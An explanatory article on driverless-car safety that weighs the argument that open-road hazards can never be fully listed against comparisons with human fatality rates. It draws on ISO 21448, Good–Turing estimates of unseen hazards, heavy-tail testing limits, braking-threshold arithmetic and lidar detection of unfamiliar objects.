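# Unforeseen hazards in driverless cars and the human-driver death rate as a safety standard

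## What is the dispute about unforeseen hazards and human drivers?

A driverless car uses sensors and software to drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Suppose one is travelling at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres a second, when its sensors detect something pale on the road 60 metres ahead. The car has three seconds before it reaches the object. If the object is a plastic bag, the car should drive on, since braking hard could cause a rear-end collision. But it may be a lump of metal that fell off a truck, in which case driving on could kill someone. Quite possibly nobody at the company that built the car ever considered this object, in this lighting, on this stretch of road.

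People draw opposite lessons from cases like this. Some point out that a public road is an open world, meaning an environment whose possible objects and events nobody can fully specify in advance. Engineers usually show that a machine is safe by listing the ways it could hurt someone and dealing with each. If nobody can finish the list, a car that passes every item may still meet a fatal hazard that isn't on it. They conclude that no check against a list can certify a car that has no human to fall back on. We can call this the open-world argument.

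Others answer that human drivers have no complete list of hazards either. People also meet things on the road that they have never seen before, and we let them drive even though some of them die or kill someone else as a result. On this view, called here the human-benchmark argument, the fair test of a driverless car is how many people it kills and injures per mile compared with a human benchmark. A human benchmark is the crash, injury or death rate of a stated group of human drivers.

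### What counts as driverless

The dispute is about automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving under set conditions, without expecting a human to take over. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which includes the roads, weather and speeds the builders designed the system for. A domain might be the surface streets of one city in any weather milder than a snowstorm.

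SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into levels of automation from 0 to 5. A Level 0 car may give warnings but controls nothing. Level 1 adds help with one part of driving, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, describes the higher levels. Level 2 systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, steer and brake, but a human has to stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the human may stop watching in specified conditions but must stay in the driver's seat and respond when the car alerts them. Such cars are very rare. Level 4 systems do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company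 Alphabet, are Level 4. A Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions, but no such car exists.

The important distinction in this dispute is between Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation. Up to Level 3, a human must ultimately deal with the pale object, while from Level 4 the system must cope alone or at least bring the car to a safe stop.

In a 2015 talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving car project (later Waymo), argued against expecting driver assistance to improve gradually until the human has nothing left to do. He said that the better the system gets, the less reliable its human supervisor becomes. In 2013 the project had lent cars to 100 Google employees, who were given two hours of training and told to pay attention. While travelling at 65 miles per hour on a freeway, one man noticed that his phone was low, turned round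 to get a laptop out of his backpack, turned round again for the cable, and plugged the phone in.

Urmson also said that an assistance system cannot brake whenever a pedestrian might step into the road, because drivers will not put up with a car that brakes unexpectedly. A driverless system can slow down to get a better view, but it also has to get far more decisions right. By Urmson's rough figures, American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, while a driverless system makes around 1,000 decisions a mile. To match human drivers, the system would therefore have to make something like 100 million decisions between crashes.

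### The open-world argument

In the same talk, Urmson gave the best-known early example of an unforeseen hazard. A few months earlier, Google's cars had come across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on a road in Mountain View, California. Urmson said there was "nowhere in the DMV handbook" that covered this, but he told it as a success story because the cars slowed down and drove safely. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), the project's monthly bulletin, made this caution a general policy. The cars had to cope "even if we've never seen that exact situation before" by slowing down when they could not identify something and stopping when in doubt.

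The roboticist Rodney Brooks was less confident. In January 2017 his *unexpected consequences of self driving cars* quoted Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, as saying that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to true Level 5, and described a "long tail of technical problems" still to solve. That June, *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (Brooks, 2017) discussed edge cases, rare situations that the system may handle badly, on the narrow one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One morning he reached a junction where roadworks had closed the only street he could legally turn into. His only fully legal option was to sit there indefinitely, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. Should an empty car do that? Would it obey a police officer who waved it onto the pavement, but ignore a delivery driver who did the same? Brooks expected thousands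 or perhaps millions of neighbourhoods to have their own edge cases, and suspected that cars would need to be as intelligent as people to handle them all.

Safety engineers have since put the argument in more formal terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here usually a situation in which the vehicle's behaviour could hurt someone. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the legal scholar William Widen describe how companies apply the industry's standards in practice. Companies identify hazards, estimate the risk from each and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and then they call the vehicle safe. One of the standards, ISO 21448, also covers hazards that nobody has found yet, and developers are meant to keep reducing their number by testing. But it still relies on the assumption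 that developers will have found enough of them before release.

Koopman and Widen doubt that this will always be possible, because hazards may have a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event, each extremely rare, together make up a large share of all events. In their example, which is similar to the plastic bag, software might class the yellow tape around an emergency scene as flimsy plastic that a car can safely hit. The software would be right that hitting the tape is safe, but the car would then drive into the scene.

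The European engineers Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) went further in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, writing that it is "inherently impossible" to define an operational design domain completely. To write a finite specification, designers have to divide the world into what matters to the car and what does not. But anything physically possible can happen, so every such division is wrong somewhere. Even on a motorway, where the usual traffic is well known, a cyclist may turn up illegally.

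In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman treats a situation as an edge case if the training data contain too little of it, even if it looks ordinary to a person. He compares two people who each have a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the two situations differ in how these are combined.

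These engineers agree that a complete list of hazards is not available, which I think is hard to dispute. None of them goes further and concludes that full autonomy can never be shown to be safe, though people sometimes draw that conclusion for them. Marko and colleagues want manufacturers to keep monitoring and improving cars after release. Koopman and Widen write that finding enough hazards in advance "might not be possible", but they allow that there may be technical ways to reach acceptable safety despite a heavy tail. Brooks expected driverless cars to arrive, but slowly. He was too pessimistic about the first of them, since Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

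### The human-benchmark argument

In a comment on Brooks's essay, a reader named Brad wrote that companies feed every odd event into simulators and test their cars on thousands of variations of it, so the number of situations that cause trouble keeps falling. He said the number would never reach zero and might level off, and the only question was when it would be small enough to deploy the cars. "Humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them," he wrote. Brooks answered that he could not work out what they disagreed about, since he too expected the problems to be solved eventually, though that might take thirty years for his own neighbourhood.

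Anyone who argues this way needs a figure for human drivers, usually the fatality rate, which is deaths divided by miles driven. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash involving a motor vehicle on a public road, whether or not they were in a vehicle. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives the latest full-year figures, an estimated 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 39,254 deaths and a rate of 1.19 in 2024. Only 2014, at 1.08, had a lower rate.

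The national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is equivalent to one death every 91 million miles. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,500 years to cover that distance. State rates vary widely, from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, or from one death per 213 million miles to one per 63 million.

Deaths have kept falling since. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles, or one death per 98 million miles. The rate for the first half of 2025, 1.05, is a better comparison than the full-year rate of 1.10, because in every year since 2014 the second half has had more deaths per mile than the first.

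Most of the American evidence on driverless cars comes from one company, Waymo, whose smaller rivals include Zoox. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026) and operated in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). Its fleet adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), so it now takes about five and a half months to cover the average distance Americans drive per road death.

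### Why the two arguments do not meet

In July 2026, IIHS president David Harkey said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", after his researchers found fewer crashes per mile. That year Koopman wrote that the industry had not yet caught enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, and that doing so was easily a decade away, if it was possible at all. Harkey was describing miles the cars had already driven, while Koopman was worried about what they would meet as fleets grew and spread to more cities.

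Both kinds of claim can be true of the same fleet. Suppose a fleet kills one person every 200 million miles, and every death comes from a situation that no engineer had listed. The open-world argument would be right about each death, but the fleet would still kill at less than half the American rate. So a bizarre crash does not refute the human-benchmark argument, and a fleet can have a low crash rate even if nobody has found all the hazards. A car might also pass ten thousand listed scenarios and then kill at twice the human rate because of things outside the list.

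The open-world argument runs into trouble if someone uses it to rule out driverless cars forever. A driving test covers a handful of manoeuvres and leaves out most rare hazards, so the same argument would seem to rule out teenage drivers too. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, gave the usual answer to Tech Brew in February 2026. He said that collecting every edge case "doesn't work very well" because new ones never stop coming, but a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education can reason through a situation that she has never seen.

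This argument also assumes that people extrapolate to new situations much better than driving software does. That is a claim about particular software, and it could stop being true. Olson himself thinks that systems able to reason about how people behave will need far less data. If a fleet went wrong whenever it met something new, and new things were common, the failures would show up in its crash rate. They would take much longer to show up if dangerous new situations were very rare. Koopman grants that "humans have edge cases too" and says the question was always whether engineers could catch enough of them, not all of them. Brad wrote something similar in 2017.

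The human-benchmark argument has a different weakness. It can't guide the decision to send out the first cars with nobody at the wheel, because there are no driverless miles yet from which to calculate a death rate. The same problem returns in a milder form with each new city and each major software change, when the record from earlier miles may no longer apply. Whoever makes the decision has to rely on testing and on a judgement about how much the testing missed.

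## Can every hazard be listed in advance or found by testing?

Before a company deploys driverless cars, its engineers can try to think of the hazards, or its test cars can drive around until they encounter them. Both methods miss some hazards, so it matters how many they miss and whether the company can find that out before the public does. Biologists had a similar problem estimating how many butterfly species they had not yet seen, and the statistics they used apply quite well to road hazards. But the estimates depend heavily on what counts as one kind of hazard.

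### Why nobody can finish the list

If an engineer describes a road scene by 20 features, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and where the nearest pedestrian is looking, and allows each feature five settings, there are 5²⁰ possible scenes. That is about 95 trillion, nearly 30 times the number of miles Americans drive in a year. Most of these scenes are harmless and many will never happen, but checking the features one at a time will not pick out the dangerous scenes. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, showed image-recognition software missing a person next to a light pole, although both are common on streets. Koopman has since described an early perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its builders had not trained it in rain or around roadworks.

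New hazards also appear after engineers have finished their list. An engineer listing hazards in 2016 would have had no reason to include the rental scooters that spread across American pavements in 2018.

Even if the world never changed, engineers could specify only what they had thought of. The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an uncommon road sign that a car cannot process properly because nobody included it in the specification. Sometimes nobody can say in advance what the right behaviour would be. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, a 2018 paper on simulated testing, describes a hypothetical case in which an out-of-control truck comes up behind a driverless car, which can escape only by running a red light. Whether it should do so depends on who is near the junction. Under a rulebook that forbids running red lights without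 exception, the escape would count as an error.

Gansch and Adee (2023), two engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, explain in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* why more measurement doesn't solve this problem. They imagine astronomers who know of only two planets. The astronomers can improve their predictions by measuring more precisely how mass is spread within each planet, but this doesn't prepare them for a third planet, which they discover only when the first two move in a way their model rules out. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, and they think developers of cars for open roads can never dismiss it completely. They recommend restricting the operational design domain and watching the cars closely after release. They doubt that safeguards inside the car, such as overlapping sensors, can do much about hazards its designers never imagined. They may be too pessimistic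 about the simplest fallback, slowing down for anything the car cannot identify.

### What ISO 21448 requires instead

ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 traces the dangerous behaviour to a weakness in the system, either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the equipment can do. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign, on that road, led to the mistake.

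The standard then sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out the four resulting areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario can move between areas. The misread road sign starts in Area 3, moves to Area 2 when a test driver notices the braking, and reaches Area 1 once engineers fix the problem. The developers' job is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. Nobody can inspect Area 3 directly, because a scenario leaves it once somebody finds it.

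*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on applying the standard to AI-based driving systems, describes the steps in order. Developers first decide how much risk they will accept. They look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, estimate how likely the resulting hazards are, and compare the risk with their limit. Then they test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any of these steps, they change the system. Otherwise they assess the remaining risk, release the car, and keep looking for problems while it is in use.

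Under the standard, usually called SOTIF (short for "safety of the intended functionality"), developers never need a complete list of hazards. They have to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small", a test quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023).

The company has to define how small that is by setting an acceptance criterion. The standard's first example is a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres, which developers derive from traffic statistics. So the standard that deals with unknown hazards lets developers use something close to a human benchmark. They also need a testable target, such as an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

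The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no way to estimate how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements. They wrote that manufacturers could not tell when a car was ready for release. Their complaint about the standard is fair, although statisticians have had a tool for part of the problem since the 1950s.

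### How long until every kind has turned up?

The simplest version of the problem is the coupon-collector problem. Cereal packets contain picture cards in six equally common designs, and the task is to work out how many packets a child will need to collect the full set.

When the child has k of the six designs, the chance that the next packet contains a new one is (6 − k)/6, so the average wait for a new design is 6/(6 − k) packets. Adding up the waits gives 6/6 + 6/5 + 6/4 + 6/3 + 6/2 + 6/1, or an average of 14.7 packets, including six for the last design. For N equally common kinds, the average is N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), which is about 519 draws for 100 kinds and about 1.2 million for 100,000 kinds.

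Hazards are not equally common, and when some kinds are much rarer than others, finding the rarest takes most of the time. If a kind makes up a share p of all events, the chance of missing it in n events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. It takes about 3,000 events to be 95% sure of seeing a one-in-a-thousand kind, and about 3 million for a one-in-a-million kind. The child knows when to stop because the number of designs is printed on the packet, but testers don't know how many kinds of hazard there are or how rare the rarest one is.

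The Good–Turing estimate gets round this. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and its name also credits Alan Turing. It gives the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next event is of a kind not yet observed. The formula is

unseen mass ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a log of 1,000 surprises contains 50 kinds that turned up once, there is about a 5% chance that the next surprise will be something new.

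A log of past events can show roughly how likely the next event is to be of a new kind. If an entry's kind appears nowhere else in the log, that entry would have been new to somebody who had seen only the others. The share of such entries is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once and n is the number of entries. Provided that future events come from the same source, the chance that the next one is new should be about the same.

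A low unseen mass does not mean the list is nearly complete. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes questions that people tend to confuse. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he might find on a return trip. The answer depends on the length of the trip. Corbet would need only the unseen mass if he went back to catch a single butterfly, but he would need the total number of species if he stayed forever.

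Statisticians can forecast fairly well how many new species a return trip will find if it is no longer than the original trip. Forecasts for longer trips quickly get worse, and eventually they are impossible without an assumption about how the rare species are distributed. Estimating the total number of hazards is like forecasting an endless trip, so a company might know quite accurately how often its cars will meet a new hazard next month and still have no idea how many hazards exist.

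### Koopman's heavy-tail example

Koopman's NASA slides describe a hypothetical fleet that meets one unsafe "surprise" every million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the company records about 1,000 surprises. There might be 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, or 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Either way, the total rate is one surprise per million miles.

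With 100 kinds and 1,000 surprises, the company sees each kind about ten times on average. The chance of never seeing a given kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, and the chance of seeing it exactly once is about 0.045%. Across all 100 kinds, the expected number seen exactly once is 0.045, and dividing that by 1,000 surprises gives an unseen mass of about 0.005%. The company will nearly always have seen every kind, and if its fixes work, the surprises stop.

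With 100,000 kinds, the company expects to see each kind 0.01 times. It will see about 995 kinds, or 1%, and about 990 of those only once. Dividing 990 by 1,000 gives an unseen mass of 99%. If the engineers then fix all 995 kinds perfectly, the remaining 99,005 will still produce a surprise every 1.01 million miles, so a billion miles of testing will have barely reduced the rate of surprises.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
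|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Expected sightings of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds seen at least once | about 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once, on average | 0.045 | 990 |
| Good–Turing unseen mass | 0.005% | 99% |
| Average miles between surprises after all fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

More driving would not help much in the 100,000-kind case. A second billion miles would turn up about 985 new kinds. Seeing every kind would take about 1.2 million surprises and so about 1.2 trillion miles, which Waymo's current fleet would need some 6,000 years to drive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, a 2020 paper on when to release such cars, likewise says that with a heavy tail, it might cost too much to find enough of the unknown hazards, even if all the evidence about known ones suggests that the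 car is ready.

Koopman gives the same warning about test tracks and simulators in his slides: "Only tests things you have thought of!" This is slightly too strong, because a simulator can combine familiar elements in ways nobody planned, but someone still has to supply those elements. The 2018 paper with the runaway truck describes a method for estimating how often a simulated car comes too close to a crash. The method starts from a probability distribution over traffic conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles. If that distribution contains no rental scooters, the simulated car will never encounter one, however many miles it drives.

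All the numbers in Koopman's example are invented, and the slide that applies the idea to real roads has a question mark in its title. A company could use Good–Turing to answer that question from its own records. The two imaginary fleets have the same number of surprises per mile, so nobody could tell them apart by their overall safety records. But one fleet's log would consist almost entirely of repeats, while nearly every entry in the other's would be unique.

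### Attempts to measure coverage

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies the coupon-collector problem to drone recordings of German motorway traffic. The researchers, from a technical university in Ingolstadt and the carmaker Audi, cut the recordings into three-second scenarios, each with one target vehicle and up to eight others around it. A neural network compressed the vehicles' positions and speeds into a short code and matched it to the nearest entry in a catalogue. The researchers trained the network on 9,841 scenarios and made three catalogues, with 64, 128 and 253 categories in use.

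They then added an imaginary category that the data had missed and assumed a frequency for it. A computer drew scenarios at random until every category had appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeated this 100,000 times. The researchers noted how many draws were enough in 95% of the runs:

| Assumed frequency of the missing category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
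| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

By this measure, the 9,841 scenarios were enough only for the coarsest catalogue and the most common missing category. Finer catalogues group together scenarios that are more alike, but they need more data because some of their categories are very rare.

Most of these figures follow from the 3/p rule. A missing category with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 draws, whichever catalogue the researchers use. The jump to 29,986 in the top row is about what one would expect if the rarest of the 128 categories contained only one of the 9,841 scenarios. Researchers can use the method to plan how much data to collect for an assumed rarity, but it does not measure how rare the missing categories are.

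The data also limit what we can conclude from the result about hazards. The scenarios record only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a mattress on the road could never become a category of its own. The team had balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing lane to the left and changing lane to the right about equally common, so the frequencies are not those of real traffic.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, start from the Good–Turing estimate instead. They reason that a machine-learning system is unreliable in situations that appear only a few times in its data, as well as in those that never appear. Blind-spot mass is the probability that the next event falls in a state that has been observed fewer than a chosen number of times. With a threshold of five, they got about 95% both for readings from wrist-worn motion sensors, which record the wearer's activity,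 and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis.

Neither dataset involves driving, and the 95% should not be applied to cars. That figure depends on how finely the researchers divided their states. In the wrist data, walking accounts for 307 of the 1,674 short recordings and climbing stairs for 134, so both are far above the threshold of five. The team reached 95% by also splitting the recordings by small differences in tilt and intensity of movement. When they divided a public dataset into 14, then 44, then 78 states, the blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

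Pal and colleagues' calculation also has a problem. They estimated the probability of each state by its share of the sample, so an unseen state gets a probability of zero. The 95% therefore means that 95% of the observations were of states seen one to four times. That is a reasonable warning about thin data, but it leaves out the unseen states that Good–Turing was meant to capture.

### The curse of rarity

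After finding a rare hazard, the company must still train the car to handle it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this would be hard even if hazards had no heavy tail. Their reason, which they call the curse of rarity, is that dangerous events are so uncommon, among so many possible driving situations, that nearly all the data a car collects contain very little information about them.

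Neural networks can fail to learn from rare hazards because of how they are trained. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would adjust the network, and applies the average adjustment. Hours of uneventful driving teach the network almost nothing about avoiding a crash, but they add random variation to that average. If one example in a million is safety-critical, its contribution is easily lost among the rest.

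Liu and Feng compare this ordinary average with one that keeps only the adjustments from critical examples and replaces all the others with zero. Both give the right answer on average, but the ordinary average varies more from batch to batch. If one example in N is critical, its variance is at least N times as large. For events that occur once in a million examples, training would therefore need about a million times as many examples to get an equally steady result.

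For simplicity, the proof assumes that adjustments from ordinary driving cancel out exactly and that a critical example is no more likely than an ordinary one to call for a large adjustment. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is approximately true mainly at the start of training. The factor of a million therefore shows how badly the problem scales, but it is not a measurement of any real system. Liu and Feng report that in practice driving data often contain more than a million ordinary examples for each critical one, while existing methods for correcting such imbalances usually cope with ratios below a thousand. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they have fewer close calls to learn from.

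Liu and Feng suggest three ways to deal with the rarity of dangerous events, which developers can combine: collect or generate more of these events for training, build systems that reason better from little data, or make the events less common, for instance by driving defensively. Their rarity evidently doesn't rule out driverless service. Liu and Feng wrote in 2024 that no Level 4 cars were commercially available, but by then Waymo had been carrying the public in Phoenix without drivers for more than three years.

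### When one fix covers many hazards

The two halves of Koopman's example could describe the same surprises on the same roads, grouped differently. If we sort the 100,000 kinds of surprise into 100 classes of 1,000 kinds each, a mattress, a sofa and a ladder lying in the lane are three kinds, but they all belong to a class we could call "solid object in my path". Each class turns up once every 100 million miles, so the company sees each about ten times in a billion miles, and the unseen mass drops from 99% to 0.005%.

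Which of these figures is right depends on the car, because two hazards count as the same kind here if one fix handles both. If engineers teach the software to recognise mattresses, it still won't be prepared for the sofa, but if they teach it to stop for anything solid, it will handle both. They can't tell from a log whether a fix will handle other hazards, so they have to test it on hazards they didn't use to develop it.

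The result depends heavily on how many other kinds of hazard each fix covers. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of hazard and the engineers fix the 995 they see in a billion miles. If each fix also covers 50 other kinds, chosen at random, the distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to about 1.7 million. If each fix covers 500 others, it grows to nearly 150 million.

The best reply to the open-world argument, as it applies to testing, is that the number of hazard classes that matter could be quite small, even though nobody can list every instance. In Pittsburgh, people reserve parking spaces by putting chairs in them. A car that knows nothing of this custom can still avoid hitting the chair. Human drivers presumably rely on something similar. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, and they suggest that models trained on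 large amounts of language and images may help cars to reason in the same way, although such models still make things up. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman accepts that using observed situations to think up whole classes of unusual ones will help, but warns that a heavy tail could still defeat developers who simply drive, wait for a failure and fix it.

Some hazards are hard to group in this way. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, with what looked like a clear gap between them. He slowed down because something seemed wrong, then realised that the dog was straining against a cable leash he could not see. A rule about solid objects would not have helped a car whose sensors also missed the cable. The yellow tape around an emergency scene is harder still, because the tape itself is flimsy and the danger comes from what it means.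 There are probably few classes of physical obstacle, but there is much less reason to think the same of hazards that depend on what people intend or what a sign means in its context.

Koopman points out that retraining does not always correct a mistake the company already knows about. He suspects this is a particular problem for software that learns the whole driving task at once, because engineers struggle to work out which new data would correct a specific mistake.

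Good–Turing has a further weakness when a fleet expands, because it assumes that future surprises will come from the same source as past ones. A thousand surprises in Phoenix allow a decent estimate for the next one in Phoenix, but not for the first winter in a snowy city. A major software update can cause the same problem, since the new version may have trouble with things the old one handled. Surprises also come in clusters. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and strands 300 cars, the log gains 300 entries of one kind. This increases n without adding any kinds seen once, so the unseen mass looks smaller than it is. Eriksson deals with the same problem in butterflies, which tend to turn up together, by treating each day's catch as one observation, and a company could similarly count the power cut once.

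### Why an incomplete list need not mean high risk

If the heavy tail is real and a company has seen only 1% of 100,000 kinds of surprise, the danger of its cars still depends on how often a surprise kills someone. Koopman's example has one unsafe surprise every million miles but doesn't give the share that are deadly. If one in 1,000 kills someone, the cars cause one death every billion miles, about an eleventh of the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At one in ten, they kill at about nine times the American rate. The cars match the American rate at about one death for every 90 surprises.

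The number of kinds of hazard does not enter this calculation, but it affects whether the company can improve. With 100 kinds, a dangerous fleet could become safe after a billion miles of driving and careful fixes. With 100,000 kinds and narrow fixes, it would stay about as dangerous as it was. An incomplete list of hazards is therefore a good reason to doubt a company that promises to improve a bad record through fixes, but a weaker reason to distrust a fleet that already has a good record and keeps driving in similar conditions.

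The share of surprises that will be fatal is hard to know in advance. One version of Pal and colleagues' formula weights each state by how much harm it could do. In their illustration, a fall gets a weight of 1 and walking gets 0.2. But people have to choose these weights, and they can't choose one for a hazard they haven't thought of. If the rarest hazards also tend to be the deadliest, a log full of minor surprises will make the fleet look safer than it is.

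## How does a car deal with something it does not recognise?

A car that detects a pale object on the road 60 metres ahead can act sensibly without identifying it. The car has to decide whether to brake, and the right choice depends on how likely the object is to be solid and how bad each mistake would be.

Call the probability that the object is solid p. If the car drives on, its expected cost is p × C_hit, where C_hit is the cost of a collision. If it brakes hard, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has braked for nothing, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_brake. Here C_brake covers the jolt to the passengers and the risk that the car behind runs into them. Braking is the better choice when

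p × C_hit > (1 − p) × C_brake,

which rearranges to

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit).

If a collision is 50 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the chance that the object is solid is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore brake even if it estimates a 97% chance that the object is a bag. With objects right at the threshold, it will brake for about 50 harmless ones for every solid one.

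The threshold changes with the traffic. If a truck is following closely and a collision ahead would do only five times as much harm as braking, the threshold rises to 1/6, or 17%. On an empty road it might be well under 1%. The formula assumes that braking prevents the collision. If the car is too close to stop, C_hit should include only the harm that braking would avoid, which also raises the threshold.

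Human drivers have a third option, swerving, which is often dangerous. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) estimates that debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the US from 2018 to 2023. These crashes injured 5,467 people a year and killed 72, about 0.2% of American road deaths. Crashes in which a driver had tried to avoid an object, usually by swerving, accounted for 11% of the debris crashes but 49% of the deaths. There was one death for every 165 of these crashes, compared with one for every 1,200 or so in which a vehicle hit something lying in the road. The data leave out drivers who swerved without crashing, so they don't prove that swerving is seven times as dangerous as hitting the object.

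No national database records debris reliably, so the researchers made rough national estimates from 901 police reports in Michigan. Their 95% confidence interval for annual deaths runs from 55 to 89. Many of the objects were tyres, but others included sofas, kayaks and barbecue grills. In about a fifth of the debris crashes, the police never identified the object.

### Detecting an object without naming it

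Engineers usually train a detector on a fixed list of categories, such as vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle. For each object, the network scores every category, and the software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The detector has to classify an object that is not on the list, such as a sofa, as one of the listed categories or as background.

The resulting probability can be badly misleading. Suppose the sofa gets raw scores of 2 for vehicle, −3 for pedestrian and −4 for bicycle. The usual conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives a 99% probability that the sofa is a vehicle, even though real vehicles might typically score 10. The conversion depends only on the differences between the scores, so a low score can still produce a high probability if the others are much lower. One simple kind of anomaly detection therefore flags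 any object whose highest raw score is unusually low.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of such methods, describes another approach for camera images. One program labels each part of the image, and a second redraws the scene from the labels alone. If the first program labelled a sofa as road, the redrawn picture will show bare tarmac there, and the mismatch with the original image indicates an error.

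Lidar can find an obstacle more directly. The sensor fires laser pulses and times their reflections, so a pulse that hits something 60 metres away returns after 0.4 microseconds. If that pulse should have reached the road surface at 100 metres, something must be in the way, and the car can detect it without recognising it.

Because single reflections can be wrong, software often combines them in an occupancy map, which divides the space around the car into small cells and keeps a running probability that each one contains something. Suppose a cell starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and a reflection is four times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. One reflection changes the odds to 4 to 99, or about 4%. After five, they are 1,024 to 99, or 91%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but spray from a wet road can easily break that assumption by producing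 one false reflection after another.

An occupancy map shows whether something is there but not whether it is solid, since even a plastic bag reflects light. To tell if an object is solid, the car needs other clues, such as whether it drifts in the wind or how strongly it reflects radar.

Researchers have found it hard to test how well lidar software detects unfamiliar objects. Earlier tests mostly took an ordinary driving dataset and treated some of its minor categories as unknown, which is a poor test of how the software handles real road hazards. Nekrasov and colleagues (2025) introduced a dataset of unexpected objects in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. According to *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), STU has 72 driving sequences recorded with a 128-beam lidar, and 51 of the sequences are for testing. The sequences include odd objects that the team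 came across in traffic and others that it put on the road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards.

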